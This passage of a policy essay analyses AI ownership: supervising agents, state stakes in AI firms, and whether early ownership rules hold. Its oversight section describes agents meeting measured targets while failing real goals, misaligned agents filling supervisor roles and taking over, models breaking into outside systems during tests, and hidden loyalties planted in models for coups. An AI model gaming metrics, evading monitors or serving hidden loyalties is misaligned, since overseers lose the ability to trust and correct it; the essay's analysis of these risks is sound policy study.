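This part of the model treats AI as a single party, so it leaves out Assadi's main point, that agents may need property law to deal with one another. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest in a world of many rival agents, none of them dominant. Even there, people would give up ownership of the agents to protect their other property. They could own land, data centres and AI companies, but the companies would have to train agents that chose to repay their training costs.

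### Supervising work the owner cannot judge

An owner can lose control long before any agent has property or power of its own. The insurance broker can easily count how many claims its forty agents closed, but to find out that one of them rejected valid claims, somebody has to reopen the files and understand them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy" in which agents meet every measured target but fail to deliver what people wanted.

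Shareholders have faced this problem for centuries. Few of them could judge a chip design, so they rely on managers, directors who watch the managers, and auditors who check the accounts. This system sometimes fails badly, as when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts, but people still trust it with their pensions. An owner of agents could similarly use some agents to check the others.

A human auditor who does bad work risks losing a licence and a reputation, and perhaps going to prison. The auditor also usually thinks differently from the manager, whereas two copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of bad work will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same cases.

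Anthropic ran into this problem when it put one agent in charge of a small shop and added another as its chief executive. The executive cut discounts by 80% and giveaways by half, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The shop became profitable, though perhaps not because of the executive. Anthropic concluded that two agents running the same model have the same blind spots. A third agent, which had the separate job of selling merchandise, helped more.

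Mohseni finds that supervision can also fail when the supervisors come from the same population as the agents they supervise. Suppose aligned agents leave 10% of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. If supervisors catch half the misaligned agents and take 40% of their resources, the average penalty is 20%, and misaligned agents die out. But the more common misaligned agents are, the more supervisor jobs they fill, and the fewer of them get caught. In this example, they take over once they exceed half the population.

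Owners of AI agents do have some advantages over ordinary shareholders. A developer can read an agent's records, give it the same task a thousand times, plant errors to see whether it reports them, and have a rival company's model check the results. A board can't test a chief executive this way. But the developer's staff run these tests and also write the instructions that shape the model, while a pension fund with a tenth of the shares only receives a report.

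Staff instructions don't guarantee good conduct either. In 2026, models from several developers broke into outside organisations' real systems during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found its cases by reviewing test records. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a faulty setup left it connected to the internet. These were therefore not simple cases of disobedience, but undisputed ownership of the models did not prevent them.

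### Which proposals need title most

Some proposals would be worthless without courts that enforce title, while others would keep part of their value.

| Proposal | What it relies on | What remains if courts stop enforcing title |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A court that can make an immensely rich company honour an old contract | Nothing |
| Open global investment | A host country that respects foreign shareholders | Perhaps the foreign governments' keys |
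| Public fund or personal shares | Companies that pay dividends and accept shareholders' votes | Whatever people have already received |
| Yearly cash from taxes | A government that can collect and is willing to pay | Whatever people have already received |
| Licences for chips | Inspectors who can find a data centre and close it | The power to close it, while inspectors still obey the government |
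| Forethought's international project | A treaty, with switches and divided weights behind it | The power to stop the machines, but no dividends |

The windfall clause depends most on legal title being enforced, because it pays nothing until the company is rich enough to resist paying. Ordinary shares are only a little safer, since they can pay dividends earlier but most of their value lies in profits that companies would have to pay out decades from now. Cash is less exposed, because nobody can take back money that recipients have already spent on food or used to pay off debt.

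Fagan's rule for agents found on public clouds is unusual because it gives legal ownership to someone who already has access, so the law protects control that person already has. Fagan's reasons for assigning owners would hold even if ownership gave people little control over what agents do, because people neglect property when nobody knows who owns it.

Physical switches depend least on courts, but they protect only the people who control them. Mohseni similarly argues that whoever controls computing power has leverage, while everyone else must hope that those in control treat them well. Under Forethought's plan, the farmer in Malawi would have a share but wouldn't control a switch, and would still need the founding governments to honour that share.

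## Whether a state that owns AI companies can still restrain them

A government will probably have to be the one that stops a dangerous AI model, whoever owns it, by refusing a licence, ordering a pause or closing a data centre. If the same government owned shares in the developer, each of these actions could cost it money.

### What a safety order would cost a public owner

*The Shareholder's Brake*, by scenarica, gives the fullest version of this objection. Regulators and shareholders both want banks to stay solvent and carmakers to stay profitable, but an AI regulator must sometimes hold back a product that would sell. If a public fund owned part of the developer, its manager would have a duty to point out what the delay cost. Each concession the regulator made could look reasonable, but after a hundred of them it might be much more lenient.

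The larger the public stake, the more voters could lose when the state restrains AI companies. Suppose a six-month delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%. At the $852 billion valuation, the 5% stake that OpenAI discussed giving the government would lose about $4.3 billion, or $12.50 per American. A fund that paid out 5% a year would send each person 63 cents less a year, which hardly anyone would notice. But if a general pause took 10% off the $7 trillion fund that Sanders proposes, the $1,030 dividend would fall by $103, enough that a politician could lose votes.

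The government also has a stake in AI profits through corporate tax, even if it owns no shares. A company that pays 21% tax leaves 79% of its profit for shareholders. If the shares are worth $1 trillion, the tax on the same profits is worth about $266 billion, and giving the government 5% of the shares would add only $50 billion. Scenarica prefers taxes because they would leave the regulator freer to refuse a release, but a delay reduces tax revenue too. The main difference is that the share price falls publicly on the day a release is refused, while the lost tax is spread over years.

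Owning shares in an AI company gives a government a reason to be reckless only if the government already gives too little weight to disasters that haven't happened, which seems a fair assumption. Suppose a delay would cost a $1 trillion company $100 billion but remove a 2% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected saving of $200 billion. Even a government that owned the whole company should order the delay. But if officials count only a fifth of the saving, because the disaster might come after they leave office, they see a benefit of $40 billion. Leaving tax aside, they would still order the delay if the government owned 5% of the company and stood to lose $5 billion, but not if it owned half and stood to lose $50 billion.

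### Restraint from inside the company

Supporters of voting shares think ownership would make restraint easier. Sanders wants the government to use its votes and board seats to "block decisions that hurt our citizens" (quoted critically in American Action Forum's *AI*). In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) think the main question is whether the public will have any say in how a few companies remake work and public debate.

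A director can learn of a planned release months before a regulator does, and can ask for the test results. The board can postpone the release without persuading a court that a catastrophe is imminent, and can dismiss a chief executive who resists. But all this requires a majority, so a government with 5% of the votes would have to win over other shareholders.

Governments can also act quickly without owning shares. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6, which had crossed the company's own high-risk threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI limited the model to about twenty vetted partners while the government reviewed it, but said it did not want such limits to become the default. The company could have refused this request more easily than a vote by a majority owner, but the episode still weakens speed as a reason for the government to buy half the industry.

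American Action Forum warns that public directors at rival companies would all represent one owner, who might manage the industry as a whole instead of letting the companies compete. That would help a government slow every developer at once. The government would also have a reason to protect the value of its shares by keeping out a newcomer with a cheaper model.

### Two agencies that promoted what they policed

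The Atomic Energy Commission licensed private reactors while spending public money to develop nuclear power. In 1965, scientists updating an older accident study for the Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people. The Commission released the papers only in 1973, after lawyers threatened to sue. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of its own experts testified that they doubted the standards for emergency cooling systems. Congress split the Commission in 1974, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency.

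The split did not immediately change how officials thought. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the old Commission.

The Minerals Management Service is a closer parallel to a public shareholder, because it handled money that depended on production. From 1982 it leased offshore oilfields, collected the government's royalties and inspected the rigs. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. A national commission found that the agency's concern for revenue had come at the expense of safety. The agency also lacked money and expertise, and had about 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. After the spill, the Interior Department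 divided the agency's work among three bodies, for revenue, leasing and safety.

These cases support the objection, but we can't tell from them how much of the harm the conflict of interest caused. The commission also blamed BP and its contractors for the spill, and a separate safety agency with 60 inspectors might have missed the same problems. Both agencies came under investigation because something had gone wrong, so the cases leave out agencies with similar conflicts that did their job well. Neither agency owned shares in the companies it regulated. The government did halt deepwater drilling for months after the spill, even though this delayed royalties, but restraint that follows a disaster offers little reassurance if the first AI disaster is very large.

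General Motors is a better test of share ownership, though its results are mixed. The Treasury owned 61% of the company in April 2010, when federal officials tightened fuel-economy rules for all carmakers. That year, the road safety agency also declined to investigate a defect in GM cars that turned out to involve faulty ignition switches, which the company later linked to 124 deaths. But the agency had made the same mistake in 2007, before the government owned any of GM.

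### What Washington has done with its shares

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts 30 deals involving ownership, worth $26.7 billion, that the American government announced between January 2025 and July 2026. Most give the government a small stake and little say in how the company is run, according to Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake*, though U.S. Steel is the exception.

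| | Intel | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | About 10% of the shares, plus warrants | One golden share |
| Income | Dividends and any rise in the share price | None |
| Directors | None | One |
| Votes | With Intel's board, except on matters that affect its dealings with the government | Vetoes over listed decisions, such as closing plants or moving jobs abroad |

Under the deal described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded, and Intel agreed to issue up to 433 million shares in return. Intel also granted warrants that let the government buy another 240 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. At July's share price, exercising them would have earned the government roughly $18 billion at other shareholders' expense. The warrants therefore give Intel a strong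 reason to keep its factories, even though the government can't vote on whether it does.

The government used its regulatory and spending power to get these shares. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel not to mistake the talks for a negotiation. He also urged it to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Intel's directors found the terms unattractive but approved the deal two days later. A shareholder is suing over what he calls extortion, while Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

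The suit also appears to target the government's promise to support Intel's sitting directors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*. That promise makes it harder for other shareholders to replace the directors. A letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) complained that the deal had "no meaningful strings attached".

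The government has had more influence over Intel than the contract gives it. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive called Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale, and that Lutnick approved. The published terms did not require the call, but Intel has good reason to keep the goodwill of a government that is its largest shareholder and also controls its export licences.

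There is also some evidence that officials used public power to help Intel. Apple agreed to have Intel make some of its chips after the administration pressed it during tariff talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026). Intel's shares rose 11% on the day Trump announced the deal, according to Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026). The administration might have pressed Apple even without a stake in Intel, since it wanted more chips made in America. But a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a similar reason to steer customers towards it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that OpenAI may have offered the 5% stake partly to secure government contracts.

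The golden share in U.S. Steel has worked quickly. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Associated Press' *White House says it blocked U.S. Steel's decision to stop processing steel* (2025) reports that Lutnick told the company Trump would use the veto, and the company dropped the plan within weeks. Paoli (2025) describes the intervention as a political reality check for the company. The case is good evidence that a golden share can stop a decision, but this veto saved a plant and cost the Treasury nothing, so a veto on a profitable AI model would be a harder test.

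The share also gives one person unusual power. S&P Global reports that while Trump is president, the listed decisions need written consent from him or someone he chooses. After that, they need the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the veto to William Kimmitt, a Commerce official, and made Shapiro the government's director. Kimmitt's agency also investigates unfairly priced steel imports, which gives him power over U.S. Steel's foreign rivals too. Commerce would have a similar conflict over AI under the FRONTIER Act, because it could suspend a model and already owns a tenth of a chipmaker.

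Congress has little oversight of these holdings. The government's stake in Intel had grown to $42 billion by July 2026, but the gain appeared in no budget document (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). The government also kept no single list of what it owned. The 2008 bank rescue, by contrast, had its own inspector general, a congressional panel and regular audits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Shareholder State* supports some of the mineral investments but warns that the government is buying stakes before it has settled how to authorise, value and manage them.

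Officials can come to care about a company's share price even when the state owns no stake in it. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November 2026, eleven days after he resigned over reports about his private life that had raised security concerns. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Trump said he had "convinced" the directors and that the fall in Nvidia's shares had "probably" influenced him. The board said it had relied on senior officials' view that Huang was no security risk, according to *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman). Trump's personal investments included Nvidia shares, although the White House says outside advisers manage them. Barring the Treasury from owning shares would not remove that kind of conflict of interest.

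### Keeping the owner away from the regulator

Norway shows that a state can own most of a company and still regulate it firmly. In May 2010 the state oil company, Statoil, lost control of pressure in a well at its Gullfaks field. The government owned 67% of Statoil, but the safety regulator answered to a different ministry from the one that held the shares. The regulator publicly concluded that only chance had prevented a blowout or explosion, and it ordered the company to review its planning.

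Whether separating the state's roles as owner and regulator works may depend on the country. In a 2011 comparison of ten oil producers, Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller found that dividing these roles worked well where institutions were capable and politicians faced real competition. A president who can dismiss both the fund's managers and the safety regulator could override a formal separation.

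Norway's sovereign wealth fund has further protections. The central bank manages it under rules set by the finance ministry, and the fund may hold no more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company. It also invests only abroad, so Norwegian officials rarely regulate the companies it owns. An American fund that bought American AI companies would not have this last protection.

A fund like the one Sanders proposes could not keep these limits intact. To get from 50% of each company to 10%, it would have to sell four fifths of its shares, worth $5.6 trillion, more than twice the value of Norway's whole fund. It would also lose most of the votes meant to let the public restrain the companies. A fund can't both control a few AI companies and be spread so widely that no safety order would reduce its value much.

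A state can become reluctant to sell its fund's largest holdings even when the fund's investments are widely spread. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owned only a small part of each big American technology company, yet in November 2025 parliament paused the fund's ethical exclusions after the finance minister warned that the rules might force it to sell those shares.

A concentrated fund could still reduce the pressure from voters by paying dividends based on its average value over five years. A 10% fall in share prices would then cut the first year's payment by about $21 instead of $103. Payments would fall by the full amount only if prices stayed down, so a regulator would have time to finish a six-month pause. Giving a golden share to a separate safety agency would also help, but Congress would still depend on the fund's money and set the agency's budget.

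### A government that owns the agents

A government that owned the most capable AI agents might regulate them leniently or, perhaps worse, could use them to escape the voters, courts and legislators who are supposed to restrain it.

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how someone could seize a country without needing soldiers and officials who might refuse. It describes three routes to power:

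- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only that leader.
- Someone could hide a loyalty to themselves in models that an army or ministry later installs.
- A small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

State ownership makes the first and third routes easier, because the government already commands the army and could refuse to license anyone else's models. Hidden loyalties are a greater danger with a private developer, whose staff could plant one in a model before selling it to the army. But a government that didn't own the developer would have a strong reason to test for them. If the government did own it, the same few officials might control both the training and the tests.

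Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders test for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent groups. Under public ownership, Congress and the courts would need their own access to the models and auditors. One national project would also remove the private rivals whose models could help check the government's.

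| Possible check | On a private owner | On a government that owns the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | None inside the company, but they choose its regulator | Can replace the government, if officials honour the result |
| Courts | Can call on police to enforce an order | Depend on the government to obey orders against itself |
| Rival developers | Can offer customers and the state another model | May need a licence from the government |
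| Staff who refuse orders | Matter less as agents replace them | Matter less as agents replace them |

A private owner starts in a weaker position than a state because it has no army and the government can shut its data centres. But nobody elected Anthropic's seven founders, and a rich enough company might buy or threaten the officials meant to control it. It could also share its power with a president willing to protect it in return. The danger from private ownership therefore grows as governments become weaker or more dependent on the companies.

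As long as courts and elections work, a government that owns most of the industry and also decides who may compete with it is probably the greater danger, because it would combine powers that are now held separately. A 5% non-voting stake would add very little to that danger, but half the votes in every large developer would add a good deal, especially if the president chose who cast them.

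## Whether ownership rules made in advance hold

Congress could repeal a law that stopped the president from choosing who votes the public's AI shares. Most of the other proposals are just as vulnerable, because they would have to last ten or twenty years while the owners they restrain grew much richer.

### Acting early or waiting

Suppose ten developers have an equal chance of winning a $1 trillion prize, and all of them pledge a fifth of it to the public beforehand. Each gives up $20 billion on average, and nine will never pay anything. A government that waited until one had won would be asking a single company for $200 billion, and that company could spend much of that on lawyers, lobbyists and friendly candidates to avoid paying.

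Early rules depend on guesses that may be wrong. Congress made nuclear fuel a government monopoly in 1946 partly because officials expected secrecy to last, and it did not let companies own the fuel until 1964. A wrong guess about AI could also deter useful work. If the public were owed half of all profits above $10 billion, a company that spent $50 billion on a better model might bear the whole loss if the model failed but keep only half the gain if it succeeded. The company might instead build a smaller model or build in another country.

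Making an ownership rule harder to change protects it better against a rich owner but also makes its mistakes harder to fix. Several governments and one AI company made such promises before the money arrived, and their records help in judging which danger is worse.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and if the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

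OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was by then in "single digits". As a further safeguard, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors. But OpenAI also warned in the announcement that it may update its implementation "as the world changes".

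The company loosened the cap before removing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times an investor's money would reach 619 times after ten years.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit with a minority stake and no control. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had already opened a review, and California's attorney general worked with her. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still dropped the cap on investors' returns. Altman wrote in a letter (OpenAI, 2025) that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

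This is a weak reason to remove the cap, because the cap limits only enormous returns and would never apply if competition kept profits down. A better defence is that OpenAI had underestimated how much money it would need. By 2025 Altman was writing about hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions, and new investors would pay less for capped shares. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, replies that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and left the old caps alone.

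OpenAI completed the change in October 2025 and describes the result in *Our structure*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27%, and staff and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

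In return, the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps allowed investors about $272 billion in total. If that is right, the nonprofit would have owned the rest:

| If OpenAI is worth | Nonprofit's claim under the caps | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
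| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $978 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these figures, the Foundation gains from the exchange only if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $368 billion, and investors already valued it at $500 billion. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the warrant, any investment after Levine's estimate, and the 20% yearly rise in the investors' limit, which could have raised it to about $1.7 trillion after ten years. Mowshowitz puts the Foundation's loss at more than $250 billion, since most of OpenAI's potential earnings would come from outcomes where it earns over $1 trillion.

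### What the nonprofit kept

The Foundation did better on control than on money. It holds special Class N shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists further conditions. On safety and security questions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

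The California Attorney General (2025) signed a separate agreement with OpenAI that ends only if both sides consent. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to weaker rights for its Class N shares. Mowshowitz condemns the financial terms but considers the control terms about as good as anyone could have hoped for.

The weakness of the Class N shares is that the Foundation's board can decide to give them up. California's list of events that require notice does not mention this, although a lawyer could argue that it would be a change of control. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Altman was on both. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. With only two of the Foundation's eight directors separate,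 the same people would still be in charge of both bodies.

The terms have held so far, but there are some reasons for concern. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. The filing doesn't amend the company's charter, so the change is more a worrying sign about OpenAI's priorities than a loss of legal protection.

The Foundation also has far more wealth than it has given away. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares, and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about $1 for every $4,000 of assets. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation started the year with only $14 million and received its shares in late October.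 Taylor (2025) announced an initial commitment of $25 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* but set no deadline. American law generally makes private foundations spend about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be over $8 billion here. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, which has no such minimum.

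### Norway's oil rules

In 1971, soon after the first big discovery, a committee of Norway's parliament adopted ten principles for the oil industry. The broad ones lasted, including those that the state would supervise all production and set up its own oil company. Within two years, parliament set aside a more specific principle, that companies should normally bring gas ashore in Norway. A deep trench separated the Ekofisk field from the Norwegian coast, so parliament let the operators send the oil to England and the gas to Germany.

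Norway also changed the terms it had offered companies. In 1965, when nobody knew whether there was much oil, it attracted explorers with low taxes. After oil prices quadrupled, parliament added a special tax of 25% in 1975. The companies protested, but most stayed because they could not take the oil with them, so Norway lost little by correcting its early guess. A government that raised taxes on an AI developer in the same way would risk the developer building its next data centre elsewhere.

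Norway's 2001 spending rule lets governments spend from the oil fund, on average, only its expected return after inflation, which parliament first put at 4% a year. Any majority in parliament could drop the rule, but in 2017 parliament kept it and lowered the figure to 3%. The finance minister at the time, Siv Jensen, came from a party that had campaigned against the rule.

Limiting spending was fairly easy because the government was already spending only about 3% of the fund each year, and the fund kept growing. Three per cent of $2 trillion is $60 billion. The rule also allows more spending in recessions, so governments did not have to break it to respond to the financial crisis or the pandemic. Norway's experience is good evidence that an easily changed rule can last when it gives politicians a rising income. Under a windfall claim, by contrast, a company has to pay more every year that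 its profits grow.

### Alaska's two promises

Alaska's constitution protects the state's oil fund, but an ordinary law sets the dividend. A 1976 amendment put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into the fund and barred politicians from spending the principal. Changing the amendment takes a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters. The dividend formula adds up the fund's income over five years, takes 21% of the total and pays out half of that. If the fund earned $3 billion a year and 630,000 people qualified, each would get $2,500.

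In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the state's dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend every year and that the governor can veto it. The formula is still in state law, but legislators have ignored it ever since. In 2025 they paid $1,000, when the formula would have paid well over $3,000.

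The veto probably did much to end Walker's career. He abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and his successor won on a promise to pay the full dividend. But legislators didn't pay it, because Alaska has no state income tax and the money would have had to come from schools or a new tax. Residents had a strong reason to defend a payment they received every year. That kept the dividend alive but didn't protect its size, while the constitutional protection of the principal has lasted.

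### The ocean floor

The deep seabed outside any country's waters is the closest precedent for sharing AI wealth internationally, because governments agreed how to divide the proceeds before there were any. In the 1970s, governments expected companies to start mining the seabed soon for nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind and created an international authority to license mining.

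A company that wanted a licence had to propose two sites of equal value. The authority would keep one for poorer countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners could also be required to sell their technology to the Enterprise. The treaty limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

The United States refused to sign, and Britain and West Germany stayed out too. Without them, the authority would have had little money and few companies to license. Metal prices also fell, so the expected mining boom never came. In 1994, just before the treaty took effect, governments agreed to remove the compulsory technology sales and the production limits, and to have the Enterprise start through joint ventures. The rich countries gave up very little to get these changes. Poorer countries accepted them because otherwise the main mining countries would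 ignore the treaty.

The United States never joined even the revised treaty. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law, and a Canadian company's American subsidiary applied within days. China and other members objected, but they had no vote on the order. One president could bypass a rule that more than 160 countries had accepted. Forethought's international AI project would face the same problem if the country with the best developers stayed outside it.

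The seabed rules are also the best argument for waiting. Negotiators spent years dividing up profits that did not exist and wrote terms that drove away the countries with the necessary technology. It is harder to say whether the rules deterred useful mining, because low metal prices would have discouraged it anyway.

### Making a promise harder to undo

Each available mechanism for keeping a company to its social purpose has a gap. Law professor Roberto Tallarita looked for a corporate mechanism that could do this and found none, according to ProMarket. That is a little too pessimistic, since two attorneys general stopped OpenAI from removing its nonprofit's control.

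Handing over shares now works better than promising profits later. OpenAI's investors gained directly when the cap disappeared, but they could not cut the dividend on the Foundation's ordinary shares without cutting their own. The company can still dilute the Foundation's stake by selling new shares. If it issued one new share for every ten existing shares, the Foundation's 26% would fall to 23.6%. Dilution may happen when OpenAI lists on the stock market, although *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman has said the company will not rush. The recipient also has to be independent, or it may give the shares back.

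A promise is safer if somebody outside the company can sue to enforce it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are all of humanity. But an official elected by one small American state is an odd choice to protect the interests of someone in Kenya. California's officials also had other interests to protect, and the first commitment in their agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state.

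Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI over its departure from its nonprofit structure. In May 2026 a jury found after two hours that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and the judge dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026). The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). A contract could avoid this outcome by naming several recipients who may sue and requiring the company to tell them about every change, so that they know when the time limit starts. The same terms would help enforce a windfall clause, though a court might still award too little.

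Constitutional protection worked for the principal of Alaska's Permanent Fund, but the United States is unlikely to amend its Constitution to protect public shares in AI companies. An amendment needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states. It would also make any mistake in defining an AI company hard to correct.

The more practical option is to require several bodies to approve a change. Suppose each of three bodies has a 30% chance of approving a harmful change and an 80% chance of approving a useful one. If they decide independently, the harmful change passes less than 3% of the time, but the useful one passes only 51% of the time. If the three bodies had identical members, they would act as one, and the harmful change would pass 30% of the time. OpenAI's overlapping boards are therefore a much weaker safeguard than the two attorneys general who oversee it.

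### Anthropic's unemployment triggers

A conditional rule is a way to act early without guessing when AI will change the economy. Lawmakers decide now what to do and let a later measurement decide when. In June 2026 Anthropic published an economic framework alongside Amodei's proposals for testing models. It recommends different measures for three levels of American unemployment:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
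|---|---|
| About 5% | Let more people open government-backed investment accounts, and let the accounts hold AI shares; training grants; wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a worse job; incentives to keep staff |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits; help for particular industries and with basic needs; incentives to replace workers more slowly |
| Unprecedented | Long-term income support, perhaps through a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or shared equity, with new taxes to pay for it |

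Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* that unemployment was 4.3% at the time and that Anthropic did not put a number on the highest level. Amodei suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains.

Unemployment figures come out every month, and voters understand them. Anthropic argues that high unemployment during rapid growth would be the strongest sign that much of society was missing out. But American unemployment has averaged between 5% and 6% since 1948, so an ordinary recession would reach the first trigger level. Unemployment rose to 10% in 2009 and 14.8% in April 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. Triggering a policy when AI isn't the cause matters less for unemployment benefits, which people need however they lost their jobs, than for a permanent change in who owns companies.

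The unemployment rate can also miss job losses, because it counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose 43 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed and AI eliminates another 60 jobs. Unemployment rises from 4.3% to 10.3% if all 60 people keep looking for work, but if they all stop looking, it rises only to 4.6% and triggers nothing. Anthropic recognises the problem and wants governments to watch labour force participation, wages and labour's share of income as well.

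Other triggers would move at different times:

| Trigger | When it would move | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | After people lose their jobs | Recessions; people who stop looking |
| Developers' profits | After developers stop spending all they earn on growth | Accounting, and profits booked abroad |
| Capital share | After income has shifted to owners, with later revisions | House rents, self-employment and oil prices |
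| AI-led research | Probably before most of the job losses | Developers' estimates of their own work |

The capital share measures the shift of income from workers to owners most directly, but it gives little early warning. In a $30 trillion economy, a rise of five percentage points would mean that owners were already receiving $1.5 trillion a year that would otherwise have gone to workers. A rule triggered by profits could take effect even later, since OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money while their models take over more work.

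AI-led research would give the earliest warning. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, so a trigger set at 25% would already have been met. But a developer that would lose shares at 25% would have an incentive to report a lower figure, so an outside evaluator such as METR would have to do the measuring, with full access to the developer's records. The measure is also a poor guide to who needs money, so it suits licences and limits on replication better than cash payments, for which unemployment and wages are more useful guides.

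Anthropic's framework leaves most sharing of equity until unemployment is unprecedented, when AI companies would probably be at their richest and hardest to overrule. Congress would still have to pass the measures, which are only recommendations. It could instead put shares in an independent trust now and set a trigger for when the trust starts paying people. Existing shareholders would bear the cost even if AI never caused mass unemployment, but the trust could return the shares if the trigger had not been met after, say, twenty years.
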